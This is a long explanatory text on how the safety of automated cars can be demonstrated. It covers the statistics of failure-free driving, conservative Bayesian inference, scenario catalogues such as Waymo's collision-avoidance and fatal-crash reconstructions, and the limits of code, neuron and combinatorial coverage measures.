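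In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for such rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure per ten billion hours. A single copy running day and night would take an average of 1.1 million years to fail. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and one failure is not enough to estimate a rate.

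Engineers can try to shorten the test with a *reliability growth model*, which fits a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers find and remove faults, then extends the curve to predict later rates. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers removed one fault and 0.08% after they removed six. The curve reached the required rate only after they removed the 23rd fault, and finding that fault would take about 340,000 years of running the program. For the other programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

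Debugging improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In a test record that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. The same objections apply when a car company plots how often its test drivers take over from the software and extends the trend to predict that the software will become safe.

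Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can still be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

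Nuclear protection software is a case where the numbers are manageable. A reactor's shutdown system acts only in an emergency, so engineers measure its chance of failing each time the plant needs it, called the probability of failure on demand. If the target is one failure in 10,000 demands, the zero-failure formula at 99% confidence gives

4.605 / 0.0001 ≈ 46,000 tests

Engineers can feed the system recorded or simulated readings and check whether it orders a shutdown. At one minute per test, 46,000 tests take 32 days.

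The test is feasible because the target is modest and demands are rare. If the plant needed the system once a year, a system that just met the target would fail to shut the reactor down about once in 10,000 years. Butler and Finelli found a similar advantage for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check the one-in-a-billion target in 16 days for a system that receives one input a month. Flight control systems and cars lack this advantage because they receive ten or more inputs a second.

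Nuclear tests still depend on the assumptions that the simulated demands resemble real ones in kind and frequency and that engineers can reliably tell whether each response was right. A developer could also treat each cut-in as a demand on a car. In the earlier example, the car crashed in one out of ten million cut-ins. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this would take about 30 million cut-ins without a crash, or 15 million hours of driving at two cut-ins an hour.

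### Adding what engineers know beforehand

The zero-failure formula uses only the test record. Bayesian inference combines the record with a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test. But a full prior assigns a probability to every conceivable failure rate, and no engineer has evidence that detailed. A failure-free test record contains little information, so made-up details in the prior can decide the result.

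Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring assessors to specify less about their prior beliefs. Strigini, Bev Littlewood and their colleagues developed the approach for applications such as nuclear protection systems, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended it to automated cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In their example, a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its car has a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles.

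The company first sets an engineering goal, ε. In the example, the goal is to be 100 times safer than a human driver, or 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The company then states how confident it is, before any road testing, that the car meets the goal. This confidence, θ, is 90% in the example, and might be based on simulation, the record of similar systems, or a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The company also states the lowest failure rate physically possible, which is above zero because a tyre can burst however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues set this rate at one death per 10¹⁵ miles.

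Infinitely many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a clean record, this prior puts the 90% exactly at the goal, because a better car would be even more likely to have produced the record. It puts the remaining 10% just above the human death rate p, because an unacceptable car with that rate is the hardest to rule out from a clean record.

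Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence, after n miles without a death, that the car meets the human rate:

confidence = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

A prior confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Over 69 million miles, a car at the goal has a 99% chance of having no deaths, which is 2.11 times the 47% chance for a car at the human rate. The company therefore needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

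Almost half of all cars with the human death rate would also produce that record. Most of the 95% confidence comes from the 90% the company started with, and the formula shows how quickly the distance grows as that figure falls:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 69 million |
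| 80% | 144 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

At 50% the result is almost the same as RAND's, and below that the conservative method is stricter. At 95% the company would not have to drive at all. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however far the cars drive, because the prior contains no information about rates below the goal.

A single death raises the required mileage far more than it does in the classical calculation. With 90% prior confidence, the formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.6 billion miles after one death, compared with 69 million after none. After one death, the least favourable prior puts the good car at the physical limit of one death per 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would almost never have a death during testing, so the death is strong evidence that the car is bad. The result depends heavily on this limit, which makes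 no difference when there are no deaths. If the company had set it at one death per 10¹² miles, the requirement would be about 920 million miles.

Shortcuts that look conservative can be unsafe. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, may be too favourable for another, such as what the average failure rate is. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the worst case separately for the chance that software will run without failure in future. Their 2026 paper covers a related problem with failure logs. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a real danger, but some logs record only that it failed. The paper shows that analyses of such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the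 analyst tries to be cautious.

### Does RAND ignore engineering knowledge?

Critics often object, correctly, that the RAND figures ignore what developers know about their car, including how they built it, which tests it has passed and what happens when a sensor fails. Strigini agrees that nobody would develop a car without extensive precautions, and he regards the Bayesian version as more realistic. The 69 million miles show how much difference such engineering knowledge could make.

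The 90% is much harder to justify. Ideally, the company would point to ten systems built and checked in the same way, of which nine turned out to be 100 times safer than human drivers. But by the zero-failure formula, showing that even one system is that safe takes about 27 billion failure-free miles, more than 100 times what Waymo had driven by early 2026, so no such track record exists. A company can make a better case for a simple backup system that only stops the car, since engineers have long experience of verifying simple systems. But a backup that stops the car when a computer fails will not help if the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

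Prior knowledge about the vehicle is more useful when the target is less demanding. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles for farms or industrial sites, with a target of one failure per 1,000 miles. If the company is 90% confident that its vehicle is ten times better than the target, it needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, instead of the roughly 3,000 the classical formula requires.

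Critics also argue that deaths are the wrong thing to count, because a car that has far fewer crashes of every kind will probably kill fewer people too. Crashes are common enough to measure. According to RAND's own table, demonstrating a 20% improvement in reported crashes takes 65 million miles, which a large company can now drive. This is reasonable evidence that a developer should use, but it cannot replace evidence about deaths, because nobody yet knows whether the ratio of deaths to minor crashes is the same for automated cars as for human drivers.

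Engineering knowledge can reduce the amount of test driving a developer needs, but the developer also has to supply evidence for that knowledge. Without it, a prior confidence of 90% is as unsupported as a claim made without enough test driving.

### What a software update does to the miles

Strictly, the zero-failure formula applies to a single version of the software. If RAND's fleet of 100 cars received an update every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. That is just enough to test the robotaxi developer's target for police-reported crashes, provided none occur, and far too little to draw any conclusion about deaths.

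Zhao and colleagues calculate how far miles driven before an update can count as evidence for the new version. Discarding them all seems wasteful when the update changes one small function, but keeping them all assumes that the update did no harm. The assessor therefore states how confident it is that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again finds the least favourable prior consistent with what the assessor has stated. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The table shows how many clean miles the new version needs to support the same claim, with the 5% row calculated from their formula.

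| Chance that the new version is worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 19 million |
| 5% | 73 million |
| 20% | about 170 million |

If the company has a 5% doubt that the new version is as good as the old one, the new version needs slightly more driving than the old one did, even though it starts with the old version's record. This is because the company began with 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but claims only that the new one is probably no worse than the old, without saying how bad it could be if it is worse. If the company can verify the new version as thoroughly as it did the old one, it may do better to assess the new version from scratch.

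Driving the old version further does not always help either. At first, more miles without failure make it more likely that both versions are safe. After a certain point, the most likely explanation is that the old version was almost perfect. The assessor must then consider the possibility that a bad version has replaced it, which no amount of driving with the old version can rule out.

The assessor therefore needs a good reason to put the doubt at 1% rather than 5%. A change to the text on the passenger screen may justify the lower figure. Retraining the network that detects pedestrians probably does not, since it can also change unrelated behaviour. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that every software version needs some road testing of its own. The same calculation applies when a company moves its cars to another city, where the software is the same but the streets,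 weather and drivers differ.

A company can also design the car so that fewer updates affect the evidence. If a separate safety system prevents most dangerous failures, and the company doesn't change it, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the driving software changes. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation. An update can change the kinds of mistakes the driving software makes, and a safety system that caught the old mistakes may miss the new ones.

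## Describing the operating conditions and building the scenario catalogue

Test driving alone can rarely show that a car meets its safety target, so developers also test it in situations they choose. They first describe where the car will drive and what it must do there, then build a catalogue of scenarios from that description.

### Writing down the operating domain

The international standard ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for describing an operating domain. It divides conditions into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic and the automated car's own speed.

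The description must be precise enough to determine whether a particular road on a particular evening is inside the domain. "Dry motorways in daylight" is too vague, because it leaves unclear whether a damp road counts as dry and whether daylight includes the minutes after sunrise, when low sun can blind a camera. An engineer could replace "daylight" with "sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon", which the car can check.

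The domain determines which behaviours the car needs. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of junctions without traffic lights. A car that uses them may have to turn across oncoming traffic, which a car that stays on motorways does not have to do. For each object or event in the domain, engineers then list what the car must detect and how it must respond. If another car cuts in, for example, the automated car must notice the lane change and slow down to restore the gap.

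A label such as "dense urban", or even a careful list of road features, can leave out large differences between operating domains. Waymo already ran driverless cars in and around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, when it prepared to start in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) compares the two domains. The new one had a lower maximum speed limit (30 mph instead of 45) and no tunnels or roundabouts, but it added light-rail crossings. Driving data showed a much larger change, with eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new domain. Crowds of more than 20 within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, and scooter and skateboard riders passed close by at speed 17 times as often.

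### Where scenarios come from

In hazard analysis, engineers start with the harm a car could cause and work back to the situations that could lead to it. One method, system-theoretic process analysis, examines each command. For braking, engineers ask what would happen if the computer failed to brake, braked without reason, braked too late or released the brakes too soon. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) combined this method with a conventional risk assessment to generate 1,880 simulations of emergency manoeuvres at a T-junction. The simulations varied the car's speed, the time to collision and the grip of the road. One mode of response, between stopping and steering clear, occupied 1.9% of the feasible combinations. Fifty random tests would have a 38% chance of missing it, whereas the analysis lets testers target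 it. The paper reports 100% coverage of hazards, but this can only refer to hazards the analysts identified.

Engineers can draw scenarios from traffic rules, such as giving way at a junction, which the car must handle lawfully. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that derived scenarios for automated lane keeping from a UN regulation. But rules describe how people should drive, so engineers also need scenarios in which other drivers break them.

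Crash records show which situations have hurt people. However, police reports contain little detail about how the vehicles moved before the crash, and records of human driving cannot include mistakes that only a machine would make. Crash records also omit collisions that people avoided by communicating, such as when a driver and a pedestrian make eye contact. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that these near misses could become crashes when the car is automated.

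Recorded driving supplies realistic speeds and gaps, and studies with cameras in ordinary cars also capture near-crashes. But serious conflicts are so rare that Waymo had to look for conditions that might lead to them, such as a high density of pedestrians.

Experts can supplement these records with events that nobody has recorded. After finding that double-parked delivery trucks were more common in the new domain, Waymo's engineers added a scenario in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of one. But expert knowledge provides little evidence of how often such an event occurs, and experts can overlook events too.

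Comparing the sources helps correct these gaps. If engineers can't describe a recorded event in the catalogue's terms, the catalogue lacks a factor. If they can describe it but one of its values is outside the listed range, they may need to widen the range.

### The six layers

PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway automation, developed a six-layer model for describing a scenario's surroundings. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to cities. The last column applies the urban version to the cut-in.

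| Layer | What it contains | Example for the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs | Straight motorway with three lanes |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails | Guardrail beside the left lane |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, covered markings | None |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | Car moving in from the next lane |
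| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, state of the road surface | Dry road, midday sun |
| 6. Digital information | State of traffic lights and electronic signs, messages between vehicles | Electronic sign showing a limit of 120 km/h |

The layers give engineers a consistent place for each fact. A tree belongs in layer 4 while it is falling and in layer 3 once it lies across the road. The layers also make some omissions easy to see. If layer 3 is empty in every scenario, the catalogue contains no roadworks.

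Engineers can also test some parts of the system with fewer layers, although camera tests must include the weather. Tests of the path-planning software must include the road and the other vehicles, but they can omit the weather if they supply those vehicles' positions directly.

### Turning a cut-in into a runnable test

The functional scenario is one sentence: "On a motorway, a slower car moves into the automated car's lane." For the logical scenario, engineers choose parameters and a range for each. The ranges below are illustrative, and a developer would base its own on recorded traffic.

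| Parameter | Range | Step | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80–130 km/h | 10 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 40–120 km/h | 10 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Gap when the other car is 30 cm into the lane | 5–60 m | 5 m | 20 m |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.5–2 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s |

Taking 6, 9, 12 and 4 values from the four parameter ranges produces 6 × 9 × 12 × 4 = 2,592 concrete scenarios. Halving the step between values in every range would raise the number to about 30,000. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that a continuous range can produce any number of concrete scenarios.

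The simulator also needs a description of how the other car moves once it is in the lane. In this case, the car stays at 60 km/h. By the earlier calculation, the EU rule for cut-ins requires the automated car to avoid a crash here.

The same rule can sort the whole grid, assuming that the other car was visible for long enough beforehand:

| Situation | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|
| The other car is at least as fast, so the gap does not close | 720 |
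| The gap closes and the automated car must avoid a crash | 1,460 |
| The gap closes too quickly for the rule to require avoidance | 412 |

The 720 cases in the first row do not match the functional scenario, which specifies a slower car. They appear because the speed ranges overlap. A car could pass these tests without reacting. In the 412 cases in the last row, a car that braked exactly as the regulation assumes would still crash, so counting those crashes as failures would produce false rejections.

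Developers should keep these 412 cases but give them a different pass/fail rule, because they can show whether the car brakes hard enough to reduce the force of the crash. Easy cases are worth keeping too, because Li and colleagues found that some autopilots fail easier tests after passing harder ones. Li and colleagues also recommend checking the tested vehicle's physical limits, including its maximum braking, before generating critical tests.

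### What can disturb the car, and what nobody has thought of

ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, organises scenarios by what makes driving difficult. A perception disturbance affects what the car detects, as when low sun hides another vehicle from a camera. A traffic disturbance comes from the movements of other road users, such as a vehicle cutting in. A vehicle-control disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a slippery surface, prevents the car from moving as its software commanded.

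Engineers can use these categories to check what the catalogue is missing. The grid of 2,592 cut-ins varies only the traffic disturbance. A car might handle a 20-metre gap on a dry road and a 40-metre gap on a wet road, but crash at a 20-metre gap on a wet road. Developers therefore need a method for choosing which combinations to test.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can occur even when no part has broken, for example because a sensor cannot see far enough in fog. It divides scenarios into four areas:

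| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car handles a cut-in at 40 metres | Area 2: tests show that it brakes too late at 20 metres in rain |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unusual vehicle that nobody has tested, but that the car would handle | Area 3: an unusual vehicle that nobody has tested, and that the car would fail to recognise |

When testers discover a scenario in area 3 (unknown and hazardous), it moves to area 2 (known and hazardous). If engineers then improve the car or exclude those conditions from its operating domain, the hazard no longer arises in service. The catalogue mainly helps with area 2, since it can contain only scenarios that somebody has identified. Developers need other methods, such as automated searches for failures and further road driving, to find the scenarios that remain in area 3.

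### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

Waymo tests how its cars respond when another road user creates a sudden danger, such as by running a red light. Kusano and colleagues describe a catalogue of more than 13,000 scenarios for the service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Of these, 48% involve a potential conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist. The tests exclude sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately.

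The engineers staged many of the conflicts on a closed track, using real vehicles and, where necessary, mannequins. They recorded the sensor data and replayed it in simulation, where they could move another vehicle closer or make it faster without endangering anyone. They generated sensor data artificially for scenarios too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those involving light rail.

Waymo compares the car with NIEON, its model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. It sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. In every group, the car must have no more collisions than the model and no more crashes likely to cause serious injury, so a good result with vehicles can't make up for a bad one with pedestrians. The model reacts faster in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, which makes the standard there stricter.

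A group full of very easy or impossible scenarios would make any two drivers look equal. To guard against this, the engineers vary the model's reaction time and check whether its collision rate changes by a statistically significant amount. If it does not, they add scenarios to the group.

The car met the criterion, although the paper gives no scores for individual groups. Compared with an earlier release, the new software braked earlier and harder for some crossing pedestrians whom the old software had passed closely, and it had more simulated collisions. The change also affected when the model driver began to react, so the result of the comparison with the model barely changed. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it. That may have been right, but comparing the car with the model can miss a change that makes conflicts harder for both.

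Waymo then checked the catalogue against road tests. It reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and simulation showed that the car would otherwise have been in a collision started by someone else. The catalogue did not cover 106 (25%) of these events. In 46 of those 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, but the gaps show that a catalogue can miss a lot even when it draws on crash data, driving data and years of testing.

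The scenarios test whether the car can handle a broad range of emergencies. They are not weighted by how often they occur, so the results cannot provide a crash rate.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has also tested its software in reconstructions of real crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They kept 72 that involved a suitable passenger vehicle on a road with a usable map and a speed limit of at most 45 mph. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that Waymo was the client or what it planned to test.

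The researchers replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. If the original driver was speeding, a car that obeyed the limit would arrive later and might miss the other vehicle by luck. The researchers therefore usually adjusted the starting position so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They also assumed that the other driver took no evasive action, which generally made the test harder.

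Scanlon and colleagues ran 91 simulations. In 52, the software replaced the road user whose unexpected action had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond, and it prevented 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8% were about as severe as before, and in all of them another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind.

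These results compare the software with drivers who were in fatal crashes, so Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) later compared it with the attentive model instead. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, they simulated 16 conflicts from the Chandler reconstructions. Waymo's software prevented 12 crashes and the model 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model by 84%. A difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the software is better at avoiding them, but the study shows that it can match a demanding standard in reconstructed fatal crashes.

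The reconstructions cover only crashes that human drivers had on dry roads in one city, so they cannot show whether the software would cause new kinds of crashes. Each simulation produced a single outcome, without allowing for errors in the reconstruction.

Using one city also leaves gaps in the catalogue. Chandler has a larger share of fatal crashes between crossing vehicles than the rest of the Phoenix area. The Phoenix area has a larger share involving pedestrians, cyclists or animals than the rest of the United States, and a smaller share involving a single vehicle. Even within one city, a ten-year record can miss rare events. If one fatal crash in a hundred is of a particular kind, a sample of 72 has almost an even chance of containing none. National records include more rare crashes, but many come from roads outside the car's domain. A developer can use both, selecting or weighting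 the national cases to match its own roads.

### Scenarios written by generative models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used generative models to fill such gaps. A language model can turn a request such as "a van hides a cyclist at a junction" into instructions for a simulator. *Learning from Risk* (2025) warns that language models used alone can produce unstable or unrealistic movements when many road users interact. Diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into trajectories, can produce more realistic motion but need a lot of computing power. *AnchorDrive* (2026) uses a language model to draft the scenario and a diffusion model to regenerate the trajectories.

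A physically possible scenario can still be a poor match for local traffic. *TrafficAlign* (2026) identifies this as a problem for language models, particularly when representing a specific setting such as a small town or a mountain road. In tests of three driving models, its scenarios produced collision rates up to 10.8% higher than those from ChatScene, an earlier method. Training the driving models on the new scenarios cut their average collision rate by up to 36.1%. This reduction suggests that many of the crashes were avoidable. A higher collision rate alone would not suggest this, because a generator can raise the rate by producing more situations in which no car could avoid a crash.

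*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a generative model that Waymo uses to produce whole driving scenes. Engineers can change the road layout, the traffic lights or the car's own actions. They can also replay a recorded drive to explore what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. Waymo reports that the scenes remain realistic even when the new route differs greatly from the recorded one, but this is the company's own assessment.

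Developers can check realism by testing whether each movement is physically possible, then comparing speeds, gaps and accelerations with recorded local traffic. That comparison works less well for rare events, because few recordings of them exist. Some researchers therefore ask a language model to judge whether a scenario is realistic. *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness* (Wu, 2025) tests these judges by altering scenarios and checking how robust their assessments are. Wu found differences between models, so a developer should test the judge before using it to accept or reject scenarios. Even a reliable judge would show only that a scenario could happen, so the developer would still need traffic data to estimate how often it does.

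## Measuring coverage and estimating what has been missed

A developer with a catalogue of scenarios has to choose which combinations to run and when to stop adding scenarios. Coverage can guide both decisions, but its meaning depends on what engineers choose to count.

| What engineers count | What 100% would show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Branches in the code | The tests ran every branch at least once | A branch can work for one input and fail for another |
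| Neurons in a neural network | Some test strongly activated each neuron | The network can still mistake a pedestrian for a shadow |
| Operating-domain conditions | The tests included every listed road type, weather and light level | The car may fail at a roundabout in the rain, even if it passed with each separately |
| Parameter bins | Every band of gap, speed and so on contains a test | The failure may depend on a parameter that nobody listed |
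| Pairs of factors | Every two values occurred together in some test | The failure may need three factors |
| Situations and behaviours | Every listed arrangement of road users, and every listed action, occurred | The list may be incomplete, or the tests too easy |

A low figure on any of these measures is useful because it points to something the tests have not tried. It is less clear whether a high figure means the tests are good at finding faults. Researchers have studied this question mostly for code coverage and neuron coverage.

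### Code branches and neurons

Code coverage is well established in conventional software, and the US Federal Aviation Administration requires a strict form of it for the most critical airborne programs. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined whether coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests will detect. They found a moderate to high correlation before controlling for the number of tests, but usually a low to moderate one afterward (quoted in Never Work in Theory, 2021). Larger sets of tests run more code and also find more faults, so much of the apparent benefit of coverage comes from the number of tests.

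*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) is more favourable to coverage. Developers usually have one set of tests to judge, so the study compared sets from many open-source projects instead of several sets for the same program. The share of statements that the tests ran was the best predictor of how many deliberately planted faults they caught, ahead of more elaborate measures such as branch coverage.

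Code coverage is much less informative for a neural network, which does nearly the same arithmetic for every input, so a few images can run all of its code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% coverage in three networks, which suggested that ordinary test data left much of a network's behaviour unexplored.

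Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same input produces 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether raising neuron coverage makes tests better. They took two methods for generating adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, and changed the methods to activate more neurons as well. They then generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks, including two that steer a car from camera images. Coverage was strongly and positively correlated with finding defects in only 2 of 64 results, and negatively correlated in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They warn against generating tests just to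 increase coverage, though they do not call the measure useless.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also concludes that coverage is a poor indicator of fault detection. In *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), which used 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, a more elaborate neuron measure had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial images, so sets with more adversarial images tended to score lower. Earlier studies had reported better results for coverage, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that those studies probably found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that high coverage contributed little.

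Neuron coverage may still be useful. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that coverage-driven testing is less effective than searching directly for inputs that fool the network. But retraining on inputs from the direct search did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had found, so the two methods seem to find different kinds of defect.

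*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several neuron coverage measures on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, which suggests that the measures mostly respond to novelty. They were better at tracking the diversity of the test inputs, which they did in 26 of 33 configurations. A developer could use them to notice that its tests are repetitive, but not to show that few faults remain.

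### Conditions, bins and combinations

Engineers can count operating-domain conditions and parameter bins without looking inside the software. The measured coverage depends on how finely they divide the domain. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that a database with only two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", can easily reach full coverage. It also separates coverage from completeness, which is whether the data contain all the relevant details. For example, a database might include every type of junction but never record whether the road was wet.

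*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) shows how much measured coverage depends on how scenarios are classified. It split 1,104 hours of simulated driving into 113,767 segments and sorted them into scenario classes. The segments covered more than 90% of the possible classes when these were based on pedestrians, but only 26% when the most detailed set was used. Arab and colleagues report 100% coverage of their parameter space, but it had only three dimensions.

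Adding dimensions quickly makes full coverage impossible. Suppose a cut-in has ten factors, such as the gap, the rain and the light, and each can take five values. Testing every combination would take

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 tests

At one minute per test, a single simulator would need more than 18 years.

Pairwise testing requires only that every two values of different factors, such as heavy rain and a 10-metre gap, occur together in at least one test. A set of tests that meets this requirement is called a *covering array*. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of factors, so the developer needs at least 1,125 / 45 = 25 tests. The true minimum is somewhat higher, because 25 tests can cover every pair for at most six factors with five values each. A standard design from industrial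 statistics covers all ten factors in 50 tests.

Pairwise coverage leaves out most combinations of three or more factors. Ten factors with five values each have 15,000 three-factor combinations of values, and each test covers 120 of them, so fifty tests can cover at most 6,000, or 40%. If the car crashes only when the gap is 20 metres, the road is wet and low sun is shining into the camera, a pairwise test set will probably miss the failure. Covering every three-factor combination takes at least 125 tests, and covering every four-factor combination takes at least 625.

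The usual defence of pairwise testing is that most faults in conventional software depend on only one or two factors. That is a good reason to begin with pairs. But neural networks may not follow this pattern, because their output can depend on all of their inputs at once. A covering array also treats every combination as equally important, however often it occurs on the road, and it tests only the five values that engineers chose for each factor.

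### Situations and behaviours

Lists of factors describe a single cut-in well, but they become awkward when the number of road users changes from one scene to the next. Mühlenstädt and Bause avoid this by turning each scene into a graph. Every road user is a node, and links show who is ahead, behind, alongside or oncoming. A computer then searches the graph for 18 predefined patterns. Mühlenstädt and Bause compared 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a set of recordings from six American cities, with 2,050 scenes they had generated in CARLA. The simulated traffic contained far too few complicated junctions:

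| Pattern | Share of recorded scenes | Share of simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle moves out of the lane ahead, at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Vehicles face oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle follows another, with nobody else nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |

Even when a pattern appeared in both sets, the simulator often left out common speeds. For one lane-change pattern, it produced too few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12–15 metres per second.

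Together, the 18 patterns covered 62% of the nodes, so many road users were in arrangements outside the list. To look for such gaps, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together in an abstract space. A recorded scene with no simulated scene near it may be a gap, even if nobody has named that kind of scene. They did not test whether filling the gaps would reveal more faults in a car.

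Another practical problem is that somebody has to label the situations in road data before a developer can count them. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) report in *SCOUT* that this takes a person 10 to 15 minutes per scene. They used 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds each from the test fleet of the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, and 68 types of conflict from SHRP2, a large American study of human driving. They trained a large vision-language model to label the scenes, then trained a much smaller network, SCOUT, to reproduce those labels from data the car had already computed.

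SCOUT scored 0.80 and the large model 0.84 on F1, which combines missed conflicts and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene and the large model took 69.4, so one processor could label all 90,000 scenes in about eight days with SCOUT instead of 72. However, SCOUT missed 28% of conflicts that involved turning vehicles. The labels used as the human standard came mostly from an automated tool, so the scores partly measure agreement with that tool. The study shows that a developer can count known conflicts quickly, but it did not examine whether higher coverage finds more faults.

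Franco-Vivo's tests with simulated pedestrians suggest that higher coverage does not always mean more useful tests. A test was useful if the pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Pedestrians who moved at random produced the widest variety of actions, but with one pedestrian on the road, only 3.8% of their tests were useful, compared with 16.0% for pedestrians trained by trial and error to create such conflicts. The trained pedestrians covered fewer situations partly because Franco-Vivo ended each test as soon as it became useful, which gave them less time to add new ones.

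### Events nobody listed

None of these measures can count events missing from the engineers' list. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) makes this criticism of methods that label scenarios with predefined tags. But a developer can use the number of event types it has seen only once to estimate how often unlisted events will occur.

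The method is called Good-Turing estimation. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to the work of Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 120 types of event appear exactly once. Then

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

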